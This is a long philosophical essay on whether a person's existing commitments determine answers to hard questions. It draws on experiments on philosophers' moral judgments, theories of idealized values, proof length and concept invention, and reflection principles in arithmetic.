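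The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles philosophers endorsed. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. Many philosophers use it to explain why pushing the man is worse. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62 per cent of philosophers who saw Switch first later endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw Push first. When the experimenters arranged a second pair of cases to sway opinion in the same direction, the figures were 70 and 28 per cent. Some philosophers had apparently chosen a principle to fit verdicts that the order had influenced.

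*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a larger experiment, with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of them were told to consider arguments on both sides and to ask how they would respond if someone described the case differently, and then had to wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. This half spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the others, but the order of the cases affected their judgments just as much. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two trolley cases equally when Switch came first and 56 per cent when it came second.

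They also tested the effect of wording. In one story, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme will save 200 of them, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone but otherwise saves nobody. A second version describes the same programmes by the number who will die, so the first leaves 600 dead. On stories of this kind, 79 per cent of philosophers preferred the gamble when the wording was about deaths, and 32 per cent when it was about lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83 and 43 per cent.

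The effect on principles did not reappear. This time 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed double effect after seeing Switch first, and 62 per cent after seeing it second. Only 66 of them took part under conditions close to those of the earlier study, too few for a proper comparison. So there is good evidence that order changes philosophers' verdicts on these cases, but mixed evidence that it changes their principles.

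Philosophers seem more susceptible to some of these influences than to others. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five framing effects. In one story, a man can distract a shark from five swimmers, but it will then kill a fisherman. The question ended by mentioning either the five people this would save or the fisherman it would kill. The wording clearly affected laypeople but not philosophers. By the stricter of two statistical tests, only stories like the one about the disease clearly affected philosophers. Horvath and Wiegmann find this only slightly reassuring, because nobody can tell by reflection alone where philosophers will do better.

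A defender of the computation view can reply that 98 seconds is not idealized reflection. People also make mistakes in arithmetic, and nobody concludes that sums have no answers. This is a good reply about the disease, because saving 200 out of 800 leaves 600 dead. Anyone who understands the numbers that way and changes their answer has made a mistake by their own standards. The reply is less convincing about the trolley, because a person can consistently treat the two cases alike or differently. To say which order led people to the wrong answer, we would have to know what they were really committed to, which is Kripke's problem again.

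The pattern of these effects also supports the defender. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that order changes people's verdicts only on actions they normally accept, and only right after a case where they reject the proposed action. The 2015 data roughly fit this. On a scale where 7 is extremely bad, the average rating of flipping the switch rose from 3.2 when Switch came first to 4.2 when it came second, while the rating of pushing the man only fell from 5.5 to 5.2. Perhaps most people's values settle that they shouldn't push the man but leave it partly open whether they should flip the switch.

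### Where people agree and where they don't

A concept might be stable in each person but differ from one group to another. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich gave American students a story much like Gettier's. Bob believes that his friend Jill drives an American car, because she has driven a Buick for years. He is unaware that the Buick was stolen and that she replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it. Of the 66 students with Western backgrounds, 26 per cent said he knows, compared with 57 per cent of the 23 with East Asian backgrounds and 61 per cent of the 23 with backgrounds in the Indian subcontinent.

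This suggested that Gettier had discovered something about only one culture's concept of knowledge. But the groups were small, and when other researchers, including Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan, repeated the experiment, they did not find the difference. In 2017 Edouard Machery, Stich and a large team reported that Gettier's verdict was widely shared among speakers of 17 languages at 24 sites in 23 countries. This is some of the best evidence that a philosophical concept can have definite content without people first agreeing on it. Still, the concept might settle Bob's case and leave others open, and Williamson would say that everyone could be making the same mistake.

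Philosophers agree much less about larger questions. Chalmers, in *Why Isn’t There More Progress in Philosophy?*, uses a 2009 survey of about 2,000 philosophers at 99 leading departments, of whom 47 per cent replied. It asked thirty questions. Only one answer, that an external world exists and we can know about it, had the support of more than 80 per cent. On 23 of the questions, no answer reached 60 per cent. Asked about the basis of ethics, 26 per cent chose duties, 24 per cent consequences and 18 per cent virtues, and 32 per cent gave some other response. Two respondents picked at random would therefore have been in different groups about 74 per cent of the time:

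1 − (0.26² + 0.24² + 0.18² + 0.32²) = 0.74

Chalmers contrasts the problems David Hilbert posed to mathematicians in 1900 with those in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*. By the time Chalmers wrote, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's 23 problems and partly solved seven more, while philosophers had reached universal agreement on none of Russell's.

Chalmers traces the difference to premises. A mathematical proof starts from axioms that hardly anyone will reject, but a philosopher who dislikes a conclusion can usually reject one of the premises without giving up much. Arguments therefore tend to make disagreements more sophisticated without ending them. Philosophers do converge on smaller and mostly negative results, such as Gettier's. Chalmers's optimistic guess is that 10 to 20 per cent more philosophers may have had true beliefs about the big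 questions of 1809 in 2009 than in 1809.

As with population ethics, philosophers may disagree only because they start from different commitments, like the people in Freivogel's simulations. That doesn't refute the fixed-answers claim, but it is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes everyone's commitments contain the same answer.

The defender can also say that the computation is very long. Mathematicians took 259 years to get from Mersenne's claim to Cole's factors, even though they had agreed rules and a way to check the result. Chalmers thinks many of the hardest philosophical questions have answers that ideal reasoners could know but people don't yet, though he leaves open whether people ever will. The defender may be right, but the claim is hard to test because we can't always tell by watching whether a verdict will ever settle. A question with no answer can look the same as one whose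 answer is a thousand years away.

### Which idealized self?

*On the Limits of Idealized Values* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers the theory that something is valuable for a person if, and because, they would value it after a suitable idealization. Carlsmith had treated this theory as roughly his best guess about what value is. He observes that its supporters can seem to assume that each person is already running a program that works out their values. Being unsure of your values would then be logical uncertainty about the program's output. This is the computation view applied to ethics, and Carlsmith doubts that most people run such a program.

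He compares people with Clippy, an imaginary robot with "maximize paperclips" written in a slot for its goal. Engineers could make Clippy much more intelligent and then check the slot to see whether its goal had changed. People have a tangle of desires, habits and intuitions instead of a slot. Nobody can check whether an idealization has preserved a person's values, because on this theory those values are whatever the idealization produces.

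To show why this matters, Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. "Galaxy Joe" wants to build a world of light bouncing between tiny mirrors to compute something the present Joe has no concept of. The present Joe would rather make a world of happy puppies, but Galaxy Joe tells him this would be a terrible mistake. The question is whether Galaxy Joe has seen something precious or went wrong in his development.

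Much smaller changes raise the same doubt. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or bad logic but would turn an altruist into an egoist. The altruist may think of this change as brainwashing, but would call it an insight after reading the novel. Should idealized reflection include reading it?

Carlsmith considers three ways to choose an idealization and finds problems with each. The first is to use one procedure for everyone, such as giving people all the facts. But the order in which people learn the facts might change the result, and facts alone don't show someone which of two conflicting desires to give up. The second is to use whatever procedure the person favours now. But people are often torn about how to reflect, and under this rule they could never be wrong about it. The third is to use the procedure the person would favour after idealization. This is circular in the way Yudkowsky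 warned about, and too many procedures would pass, since brainwashed people may well approve of brainwashing.

Carlsmith accepts that many procedures might lead to similar results. Hardly any plausible version of him would devote itself to eating bricks, so he can be fairly sure that doing so would be a mistake. Where the versions disagree, he thinks a person has to choose which of them to trust, and that this choice partly creates the person's values. Even if all the versions agreed, the person could refuse to follow them. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed to think that his own idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to reject that self and the process that led to it.

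A defender might reply that the person's dispositions also produce the choice, so it too was there to compute. In one sense this must be true, since something in the brain causes the choice. But Carlsmith points out that the choice could depend on the weather, or on what the person had for breakfast. If Ana would choose one way of reflecting after porridge and another after toast, it is odd to say that her values already contained the result. The defender's reply would keep the claim true only by making it as weak as Dai feared.

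### Uncertain or undecided

Gloor has suggested that Dai may sometimes mistake indecision for uncertainty. In his view, a person is uncertain when they are unsure about a problem that has an objective solution, and undecided when they are torn between incompatible ways of reasoning. The two states may feel the same, but an uncertain person should look for the answer, while an undecided person has to make up their mind.

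Ana was 30 per cent confident that her final verdict would be that the promise binds. If every reasonable way of reflecting would lead her to the same verdict, her confidence is like Mersenne's confidence about his number, because she has a degree of belief in something she could in principle work out.

Suppose instead that different ways of reflecting would lead her to different verdicts, and nothing about her favours one of them. Her 30 per cent might then be a forecast of what she will decide. The forecast could be accurate, but she can't decide by consulting it, just as nobody can choose dinner by estimating how likely they are to order soup. Or it might be the share of ways of reflecting that end in "it binds". But she would have to decide which ways to include and how much weight to give each, and that is much of what she was undecided about. A logical inductor would also assign such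 a question a probability between 0 and 1, but that would not show that the question had an answer to discover.

The difference affects how much it is worth to keep thinking. With the ratings Ana used earlier, driving to the airport had an expected value of 4.6. If she could learn the answer first, she would drive if the promise binds, which she rates at 6, and stay in bed if it doesn't, which she rates at 5. Her expected value would be:

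0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.3

Learning the answer is therefore worth 0.7 to her, and she should be willing to give up a little sleep for it. If there is no answer to learn, she can't gain that 0.7. More thought might still help her reach a decision she is happier with.

Someone might argue that she should still reflect as if there were an answer, because she would lose by trusting her present opinions too much if different ways of reflecting converge, and would lose nothing by reflecting if they don't. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Gloor objects that this argument holds only for people whose values are still unformed. A person with firm convictions could lose something they care about by deferring to a procedure whose result had no special authority.

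The most plausible fallback for the defender is that people's commitments settle some questions and leave others open. Ana may not know which kind hers is, but she can include that in her estimate. Say she gives these made-up probabilities:

- Every reasonable way of reflecting leads to "it binds": 20 per cent.
- Every reasonable way leads to "it doesn't bind": 35 per cent.
- Different ways lead to different verdicts: 45 per cent.

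If she counts all the open cases as "it doesn't bind", her confidence that it binds is 20 per cent. If she counts them all as "it binds", her confidence is 65 per cent. Her expected values are then:

| | Driving | Staying in bed |
|---|---|---|
| At 20 per cent | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| At 65 per cent | 5.3 | −4.75 |

Driving is better in both rows, so she can set her alarm without settling the open cases. But if the first figure were 2 per cent and the third still 45, her confidence could be anywhere from 2 to 47 per cent. Driving is better only above about 6 per cent, so she would have to decide how to treat the open cases before she could decide whether to drive.

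## Can deduction give us new concepts?

Even if Ana's commitments settle whether her promise binds, she may need a new concept to find that out. This seems to be a problem for the computation view, because philosophers often make progress by introducing new ideas, while working out consequences seems only to rearrange the ideas already in the premises. The best reply is that a bounded reasoner has to make new concepts to reach conclusions that already follow, so making them is part of the computation. The reply begins with an old puzzle about whether deduction can tell us anything at all.

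### How a conclusion can inform us

A standard way to measure the information in a statement is by how improbable it is. D’Agostino and Floridi (2009), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, give the formula, with the answer in bits:

information in A = −log₂ P(A)

If a statement's information is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, hearing that a fair coin landed heads gives you one bit. A logical truth has probability 1, so hearing one gives you zero bits. By this measure, the mathematicians who heard Cole's equation in 1903 learned nothing from it. And if A entails B, B is at least as probable as A, so B never carries more information than A.

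In 1973 the logician Jaakko Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction. Carl Hempel had earlier answered that a theorem only repeats part of the content of the axioms, as "this is a triangle" repeats part of "this is a right triangle", but can still be psychologically new to someone. That is true, but it doesn't explain why deriving a theorem can take 259 years. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that in a suitable notation we could see what follows from a statement just by looking. Truth tables are such a notation, but the table for a long formula is too big to fill in. For first-order logic, no mechanical procedure can determine in every case whether a conclusion follows.

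Hintikka answered by distinguishing two kinds of information. Depth information, the standard kind, takes every consequence into account, and no program can calculate it in general. Surface information takes into account only what reasoning up to a certain complexity has revealed, so a program can calculate it, and deduction increases it. Hintikka connected this increase with steps that introduce new individuals into an argument. Socrates took such a step when he drew a diagonal across the boy's square, since nobody had mentioned that line in posing the problem.

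In Hintikka's theory, truth-table reasoning is still uninformative, so Pettigrew's student learned nothing by completing the table. D'Agostino and Floridi object that such problems can be too hard to solve in practice. Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that a fast method for solving all of them would also solve a large class of other hard problems quickly. The conjecture that no such method exists is called P ≠ NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Scott Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in it at 96 per cent. He had lowered it from 97 to 95 when AI systems refuted a stronger conjecture, then raised it to 96 when they proved a related one.

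D'Agostino and Floridi argue that deduction takes effort when it requires supposing things that aren't in the premises. Say Ana knows that her neighbour is flying from either the north or the south terminal. If she hears that it isn't the north, she can conclude that it is the south without supposing anything. But say she hears instead that he must leave at five if it is the north, and also at five if it is the south. To conclude that he must leave at five, she has to suppose that it is the north, then suppose that it isn't, and see that he must leave at five in both cases.

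They call these suppositions virtual information, after the virtual particles of physics, which appear and then vanish. A program can quickly check any inference that needs no suppositions. Allowing one supposition inside another, up to a fixed number of levels, gives a series of stronger logics that approach ordinary logic. Checking inferences is still practical for a program in each of these logics, though the work grows with every level.

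*A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (2022) extends the idea to degrees of belief. A reasoner with a limited depth might be certain that the neighbour is flying from one of the two terminals but believe each option only to degree 0.3. This violates the probability axiom under which the two values should add up to 1, but it seems a fair description of someone who has little information beyond "north or south". As the permitted depth grows, such beliefs come to obey the axioms.

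So anyone who has to work out a valid conclusion can learn something from it. But Ana made her suppositions in words she already had, and she gained no new concepts.

### Definitions that add nothing

The simplest new concepts are those people can define in their existing vocabulary. For example, a whole number greater than 1 is prime if, whenever it is the product of two positive whole numbers, one of them is 1.

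Logicians call this an explicit definition. We can always replace the word "prime" with the longer phrase. The definition also gives a conservative extension, meaning that the enlarged theory proves nothing new in the old vocabulary. If a proof uses the word "prime" to reach a conclusion that doesn't contain it, we can substitute the longer phrase throughout. The definition then becomes "x is such-and-such if and only if x is such-and-such", which is true whatever x is, and the rest is a proof in the old vocabulary.

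Some apparent definitions do more than this. "Let q be the largest prime" implies that there is a largest prime, which Euclid disproved. Ana would do something similar if she defined a mistaken promise as "one that somebody makes only because of a false belief, and that therefore doesn't bind". The first part is a definition, but the claim that such a promise doesn't bind is a moral principle, which she would need a reason to accept.

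A reasoner with unlimited time would have no use for definable concepts. People do, because concepts can make a proof shorter.

### Bricks and ladders

Abbreviations can shorten a proof. If we call two bricks a 1-block, two 1-blocks a 2-block, and so on, then replacing the word "67-block" with a list of bricks would take 2^67 entries. But there are better ways to eliminate a definition than copying it out, and in 2003 Jeremy Avigad showed that in almost any first-order theory, a proof without definitions need be only moderately longer than one with them. Abbreviations save people a lot of writing and remembering, but they can't by themselves make an impossibly long proof short.

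Lemmas can shorten proofs far more. A lemma is a statement that you prove on the way to something else and can then reuse as often as you like. Suppose you are standing on the first rung of a very long ladder, and from any rung you can reach the next. You want to prove that you can climb 2^67 rungs. If you apply the rule one rung at a time, the proof has 2^67 steps.

Instead, call a distance safe if you can climb that far from any rung. A distance of one rung is safe. If a distance is safe, so is twice that distance, because you can climb it and then climb it again. You prove this lemma once and use it 67 times to finish the proof.

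You can shorten the proof again with a concept that builds on the last one. A number n is "strong" if multiplying any safe distance by 2^n gives another safe distance. The lemma shows that 1 is strong. If n is strong, then so is 2n, because you can multiply by 2^n twice. Doubling once from 1 shows that 2 is strong, and doubling five more times shows that 64 is. Since 67 = 64 + 2 + 1 and all three are strong, 2^67 is a safe distance. Doubling ten times in total would show that 2^1,024 is safe.

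You can define both "safe" and "strong" in terms of rungs and numbers, so using them doesn't let you prove anything about the ladder that you couldn't prove without them. Gerhard Gentzen showed in 1935 that you can always remove the lemmas from a first-order proof. D'Agostino and Floridi quote his description of the result: "No concepts enter into the proof other than those contained in its final result".

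In 1979 Richard Statman and V. P. Orevkov independently showed how much longer proofs can get without lemmas. Roughly, for each number n, there is a statement that has a fairly short proof with lemmas, but every proof without them has at least as many steps as a tower of n 2s (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on). A tower of five 2s is 2^65,536, which has 19,729 digits. Orevkov's examples work much like the ladder, with one concept built on another.

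### Boolos's curious inference

A stronger logic can shorten a proof even more. First-order logic can make general statements about things, and second-order logic can also make general statements about sets of things. In "A Curious Inference" (1987), George Boolos gave an argument that shows the difference. Write "x + 1" for the next thing after x. The premises are:

1. f(n, 1) = 2, for every n.
2. f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2, for every x.
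3. f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x)), for every n and x.
4. 1 has the property D.
5. If x has D, then x + 1 has D.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D. It obviously follows, since premises 4 and 5 give D to 1, 2, 3 and every later number, and f(5, 5) is one of those. But f grows extremely quickly:

| n | What f(n, x) is | f(n, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × x | 8 |
| 2 | 2^x | 16 |
| 3 | A tower of x 2s | 65,536 |
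| 4 | The tower function, repeated | A tower of 65,536 2s |

The logician Jeffrey Ketland explains that a first-order derivation has to work out the value of f(5, 5) by writing it as 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, and the number of 1s is at least an exponential tower of 65,536 2s. No physical creature or machine could write that down.

First-order lemmas wouldn't help enough. Gentzen's method turns a proof with m symbols into a proof without lemmas whose length is at most about a tower of m 2s. But f(5, 5) is a tower whose height is greater than the last entry in the table, so even the proof with lemmas would be far too long.

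The second-order proof takes a few pages when fully formalized and is shorter in ordinary language. We can call a thing reachable if it belongs to every set that contains 1 and also contains x + 1 whenever it contains x. If x is reachable, then f(1, x) is too, because f(1, 1) is 2 and each further step adds 2. If, for some n, f(n, x) is reachable whenever x is, then the same is true for n + 1, because f(n + 1, 1) is 2, which is reachable, and premise 3 gives each later value by applying f(n, …) to the previous one. So f(n, x) is reachable for all reachable n and x, and f(5, 5) is therefore reachable. By premises 4 and 5, the things with D form a set that contains 1 and also contains x + 1 whenever it contains x. Reachable things belong to every such set, so f(5, 5) has D.

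Benzmüller and Kerber conclude in *A Lost Proof* that a proof can become unmanageably long if it uses only the logic in which the problem was stated. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2025) proved Boolos's conclusion automatically in Isabelle/HOL, but only after people supplied one or two definitions. The program's language could already express "reachable", but someone had to pick that set out from the infinitely many others the program could have tried.

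When the premises and conclusion are all first-order, as they are here, the stronger logic can't prove anything that first-order logic couldn't prove in principle. So the conclusion follows without the concept of reachability, but anyone who has to finish the proof needs that concept. This strongly supports the reply on behalf of the computation view. An idea that nobody had thought of before could be exactly what someone needs to see what they were already committed to.

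However, the proof assumes that certain sets exist, including the set of every n for which f(n, x) is reachable whenever x is reachable. Someone who doubted that these sets exist could accept all five premises and still have no usable proof of the conclusion.

### Looking for useful concepts

In these examples a person thought of the concept, but the reply works only if computation can produce new concepts too. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, was an early program that could. It started with a few basic instructions and a set of problems. After writing programs that solved some of the problems, it looked for pieces shared by the solutions and added them to its library as new instructions. It then used the larger library to attempt the remaining problems. It learned to find the largest number in a list, then the nth largest, and then to sort the whole list by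 repeatedly finding the nth largest. Searching for the same sorting program among combinations of the original instructions would have taken far longer than the age of the universe.

For example, suppose a language has 20 instructions and the shortest solution to a problem uses 15, of which 12 form a block. There are 20^15 sequences of that length, or about 3.3 × 10^19. If the block becomes a single instruction, the language has 21 instructions and the solution is 4 instructions long, so there are 21^4 = 194,481 sequences to try.

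Adding an instruction can also make other solutions harder to find. If the solution to another problem has 15 instructions and doesn't use the new one, the search expands from 20^15 to 21^15 sequences, about twice as many. DreamCoder therefore added an instruction only if this reduced the total length of the library and all the solutions. *Derivation Depth as an Information Metric* (2026) makes a similar comparison for proofs. It measures how many layers of inference separate a statement from a stock of premises. Adding derived results to the premises never increases this depth, but the reasoner has to store them.

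Later systems used language models to write and store the reusable parts, with mixed results. LEGO-Prover, for example, collects lemmas as it proves theorems, but storing a lemma doesn't make it a useful concept. When Ian Berlot-Attwell, Frank Rudzicz and Xujie Si examined the system in 2025, they found no evidence that it directly reused the lemmas it had learned. Once they accounted for the extra computation, it did no better than simply asking the language model for a proof.

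Logical induction avoids this kind of search, because for any concept that an efficient program can apply, one of its traders already applies it. The theory therefore leaves out much of what makes inventing a concept difficult.

By 2026 AI systems were solving famous problems, and mathematicians gave mixed reports on how new the ideas were. According to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the conjecture in July and credited the AI system Claude Fable with work leading to it. The conjecture was roughly that if a polynomial map is reversible near every point, it is reversible as a whole. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao rebuilt the map by multiplying linear and quadratic polynomials. A typical cubic is such a product in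 three different ways, so three inputs can share one output. The counterexample therefore combines familiar concepts in a surprising way. Aaronson thought that two AI proofs about algebraic circuits both combined a highly nontrivial form of compression with diagonalization, "the oldest trick in the book". But Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, also quoted the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who found "a completely new bizarre code" in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Henry Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, wrote that AI-generated proofs may contain genuinely new and important ideas but are often messy and poorly motivated. Twenty-five Fields medalists complained in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that rushed announcements left no time to isolate the new methods. A computer can check the 17.4-million-line proof of the Riemann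 hypothesis, but Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expected mathematicians to be satisfied only once they could explain and reconstruct its ideas themselves.

### Which concepts did the proof supply?

Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, which first appeared in 1963 and 1964, follows a single formula through a century and a half of changing definitions. The book is a dialogue between a teacher and a class. They are discussing polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces, and Leonhard Euler's formula for the numbers of corners (V), edges (E) and faces (F):

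V − E + F = 2

The teacher gives a proof by Augustin-Louis Cauchy. Cauchy treats the polyhedron as a hollow rubber shell, cuts out one face and stretches the rest out flat. He then draws diagonals until every remaining face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds an edge and a face, so V − E + F stays the same. Next he removes the triangles one at a time from the outside, in an order that also leaves the total unchanged. For the last triangle the total is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and putting back the missing face makes it 2.

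The pupils object with solids like these:

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cubical hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Cube with a smaller cube standing in the middle of its top face | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |

Some of the class respond by redefining "polyhedron". For example, they can require the surface to be in one piece, which excludes the hollow cube. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. They chose the new definition because it saved the formula, not because the proof led them to it.

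The teacher prefers to find the step in the proof that fails. You can't stretch the picture frame flat, even after cutting out a face. The cube with a smaller cube on top fails at the next step, because the smaller cube covers the middle of the top face and leaves a ring. A line from the outside of the ring to the inside adds an edge but no face, because it doesn't divide the ring in two.

These failures give us two concepts. A polyhedron is simple if you can stretch it out flat after removing one face. A face is simply connected if every line across it from edge to edge divides it in two. Euler's formula holds for simple polyhedra whose faces are all simply connected. Lakatos called concepts like these proof-generated, and they are the best examples in support of the computation view. Someone who had Cauchy's proof and the counterexamples could find both concepts by checking where the proof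 fails, and a program could plausibly do the same.

But the class still has to decide what to do with the picture frame. They can restrict the formula to simple polyhedra and leave the frame out. Or they can keep the frame and change the formula. If the surface is in one piece, all its faces are simply connected, and h is the number of tunnels through the solid, then:

V − E + F = 2 − 2h

The frame has one tunnel, so its total should be 0, and it is. Both theorems are true, but mathematicians came to value the second more because they had become interested in classifying surfaces and the total helped them do this. Cauchy's proof gave them no reason to become interested in that.

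Late in the nineteenth century, Henri Poincaré translated Euler's formula for polyhedra into algebra and proved it by calculation. When a pupil in Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* presents this proof, the others ask whether the algebraic definitions still describe what they had meant by a polyhedron. The proof can't settle this, because it starts from those definitions. Lakatos rearranged events to suit the dialogue and put much of the real history in footnotes, so the book is better evidence that proofs can generate concepts than that they usually did.

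Philosophers sometimes get concepts the way the teacher did. In 1963, soon after Gettier's paper appeared, Michael Clark suggested that a belief counts as knowledge only if none of the grounds for it are false. He could find this condition by asking which step of Smith's reasoning had gone wrong, just as the class did with the ring. Arrhenius's theorems also seem to include some conditions that few people would have formulated without a proof to use them in.

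Computation can therefore explain where many new concepts come from and why a bounded reasoner needs them. It is less clear how it could explain why one definition is worth adopting over another. DreamCoder had a rule for this, but it depended on the problems its designers had chosen. Mathematicians choose their own problems and want different things from them. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from people who want concepts mainly for solving problems to people who solve problems mainly to gain concepts. A definition that shortened one proof and explained nothing else might please someone at the problem-solving end but disappoint someone at the other.

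Ana has the same difficulty with the two principles that fit her forty verdicts. She could state them briefly as "mistaken promises bind unless someone accepted them knowingly" and "mistaken promises bind unless someone accepted them carelessly". The rules are equally short, and she can define both "knowingly" and "carelessly" in words she already has, but the rules still give different verdicts about Saturday.

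## What of ideas that did not follow from anything held before?

Ana understood the words "knowingly" and "carelessly" before she wrote her two rules, so she built both rules from ideas she already had. The computation view is harder to apply to ideas that a person couldn't have derived, or couldn't even have put into words. Mathematics is a good first example because in it we can say exactly what someone had already accepted.

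### Trusting your own axioms

Someone who accepts the axioms of Peano arithmetic presumably thinks they are consistent, meaning that nobody could ever prove 0 = 1 from them. It would be odd to rely on the axioms while expecting a contradiction. The claim that they are consistent, usually called Con, is a statement about whole numbers, because Gödel showed how to code proofs as numbers. But by his second incompleteness theorem, the axioms don't imply Con if they are consistent. So accepting the axioms seems to commit a person to something that doesn't follow from them.

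A logical inductor has no such commitment. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that if its deductive process lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic, the probability it assigns to there being no contradiction among proofs up to a certain length approaches 1, even when the length is far too great to check. But the axioms neither prove nor refute Con, so the probability it assigns to Con converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

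In 1939 Alan Turing asked how far people could get by adding such statements over and over. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) describes his hierarchy in modern terms. It starts with Peano arithmetic and adds, for every sentence A, the principle "if Peano arithmetic proves A, then A". Logicians call these reflection principles, and Con is the case where A is "0 = 1". The enlarged theory can't prove its own consistency either, so the next stage adds reflection principles for that theory, and so on. After infinitely many stages, the hierarchy combines all the theories so far and continues from there.

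Turing proved that this process can reach any true statement of the form "every number passes this mechanical check", and that it needs only one stage after the first infinite one. Goldbach's conjecture has this form. This sounds like a way to settle the conjecture, but it depends on a trick, which goes roughly like this:

1. Describe a theory, U, by means of a program that goes through the even numbers above 2. Each time it finds that a number is the sum of two primes, it adds the axioms of the next ordinary stage.
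2. If it ever finds an even number that isn't, it adds the axiom "U is consistent".
3. By Gödel's theorem, a theory like this that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So if Goldbach's conjecture is false, U is inconsistent.
4. The next stage adds the statement that U is consistent, and Goldbach's conjecture follows.

If the conjecture is true, U is all the finite stages put together, and anyone who trusts those should trust U. But they can't tell that U is this harmless theory and not an inconsistent one until they know the conjecture is true.

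In 1962 Solomon Feferman went further with a stronger principle called uniform reflection. Under this principle, for every number n, if the theory proves that n has a property, then n has it. He showed that for each true statement of arithmetic, some version of the hierarchy reaches it. His proof uses similar but more complicated tricks. Some single paths through the hierarchy even reach every truth of arithmetic, but according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), picking out such a path is harder than picking out the truths, so endless reflection doesn't give people a way to find out everything about numbers.

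### What else should you accept?

Logicians tried to rule out the tricks by letting a person use a stage only after proving, at an earlier one, that the ordering of stages leading up to it contains no endless descent (Strahm, 2016, *Unfolding schematic systems*). In the 1960s Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently worked out where a person who starts from the natural numbers and follows this rule has to stop. But it isn't obvious that understanding the natural numbers commits someone to anything about infinite orderings of theories.

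Feferman's later idea, which he called unfolding, avoids the orderings. He asked which operations and properties a person ought to accept, and which principles about them, if they have accepted a given system. The system contains zero, the next number, the previous number and the principle of induction:

If 0 has P, and the next number after any number with P also has P, then every number has P.

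P is a placeholder, so people who accept the principle accept it for any property they later come to understand, including those they define while unfolding the system, as well as for the properties they can name today. The unfolding first produces addition and multiplication, which gives Peano arithmetic. Strahm reports that the full unfolding reaches the limit Feferman and Schütte had found by the earlier method.

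This sense of "follows" is wider than deduction from a fixed list of sentences, and it has a counterpart outside mathematics. Ana may accept that she should treat two promises alike unless they differ in a relevant way, including ways she can't yet name. If she later learns to recognise a new relevant difference, her old principle already covers it, though she couldn't have worked out from the principle what the difference would be.

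How much a person must accept depends on what they accepted at the start. *Unfolding finitist arithmetic* (Feferman and Strahm, 2010) applies the same procedure to a system for people who reason only about particular finite things and avoid general statements about the infinite totality of numbers. The system's unfolding stops at primitive recursive arithmetic, which is much weaker than Peano arithmetic.

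### Can you refuse the extra axioms?

*Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (Łełyk and Nicolai, 2023) explains that two modest assumptions about commitment are enough to force you to accept uniform reflection. The first is that if a simple, provably correct method turns every proof in theory A into a proof in theory B, then accepting B commits you to whatever accepting A would. The second is that if a very weak theory can prove that "0 has P", "1 has P", "2 has P" and so on are all among your axioms, then you are committed to "every number has P".

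Suppose you accept a theory T. For a property P and any numbers y and n, consider the statement "if y is the code of a proof in T that n has P, then n has P". T proves every statement of this kind, because either y is the code of such a proof, in which case T proves that n has P, or it isn't, which T can check. So you can add all these statements to T as axioms without proving anything new. By the second assumption, the enlarged list commits you to the general claim that whenever T proves that a number has P, the number has P. By the first assumption, T already committed you to this claim. Neither assumption alone takes you beyond an ordinary theory like Peano arithmetic.

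Someone could resist the second assumption and, as a logical inductor does, give higher probability to the instances of a generalisation than to the generalisation itself. Most mathematicians would think this too cautious, but it isn't contradictory.

The philosopher Walter Dean raises a different objection, that some people accept a theory for reasons that don't support anything stronger. William Tait, for example, argued that primitive recursive arithmetic contains exactly the reasoning available to a strict finitist. But uniform reflection for an even weaker theory yields all of Peano arithmetic's induction. So if accepting a theory always commits people to uniform reflection, Tait's finitist can't consistently stop at primitive recursive arithmetic. The same difficulty arises for Daniel Isaacson, who thinks Peano arithmetic captures the truths that people can perceive from their grasp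 of the number structure, and that anything further relies on hidden higher-order ideas. Brauer (2022) tries to answer Dean's objection in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*.

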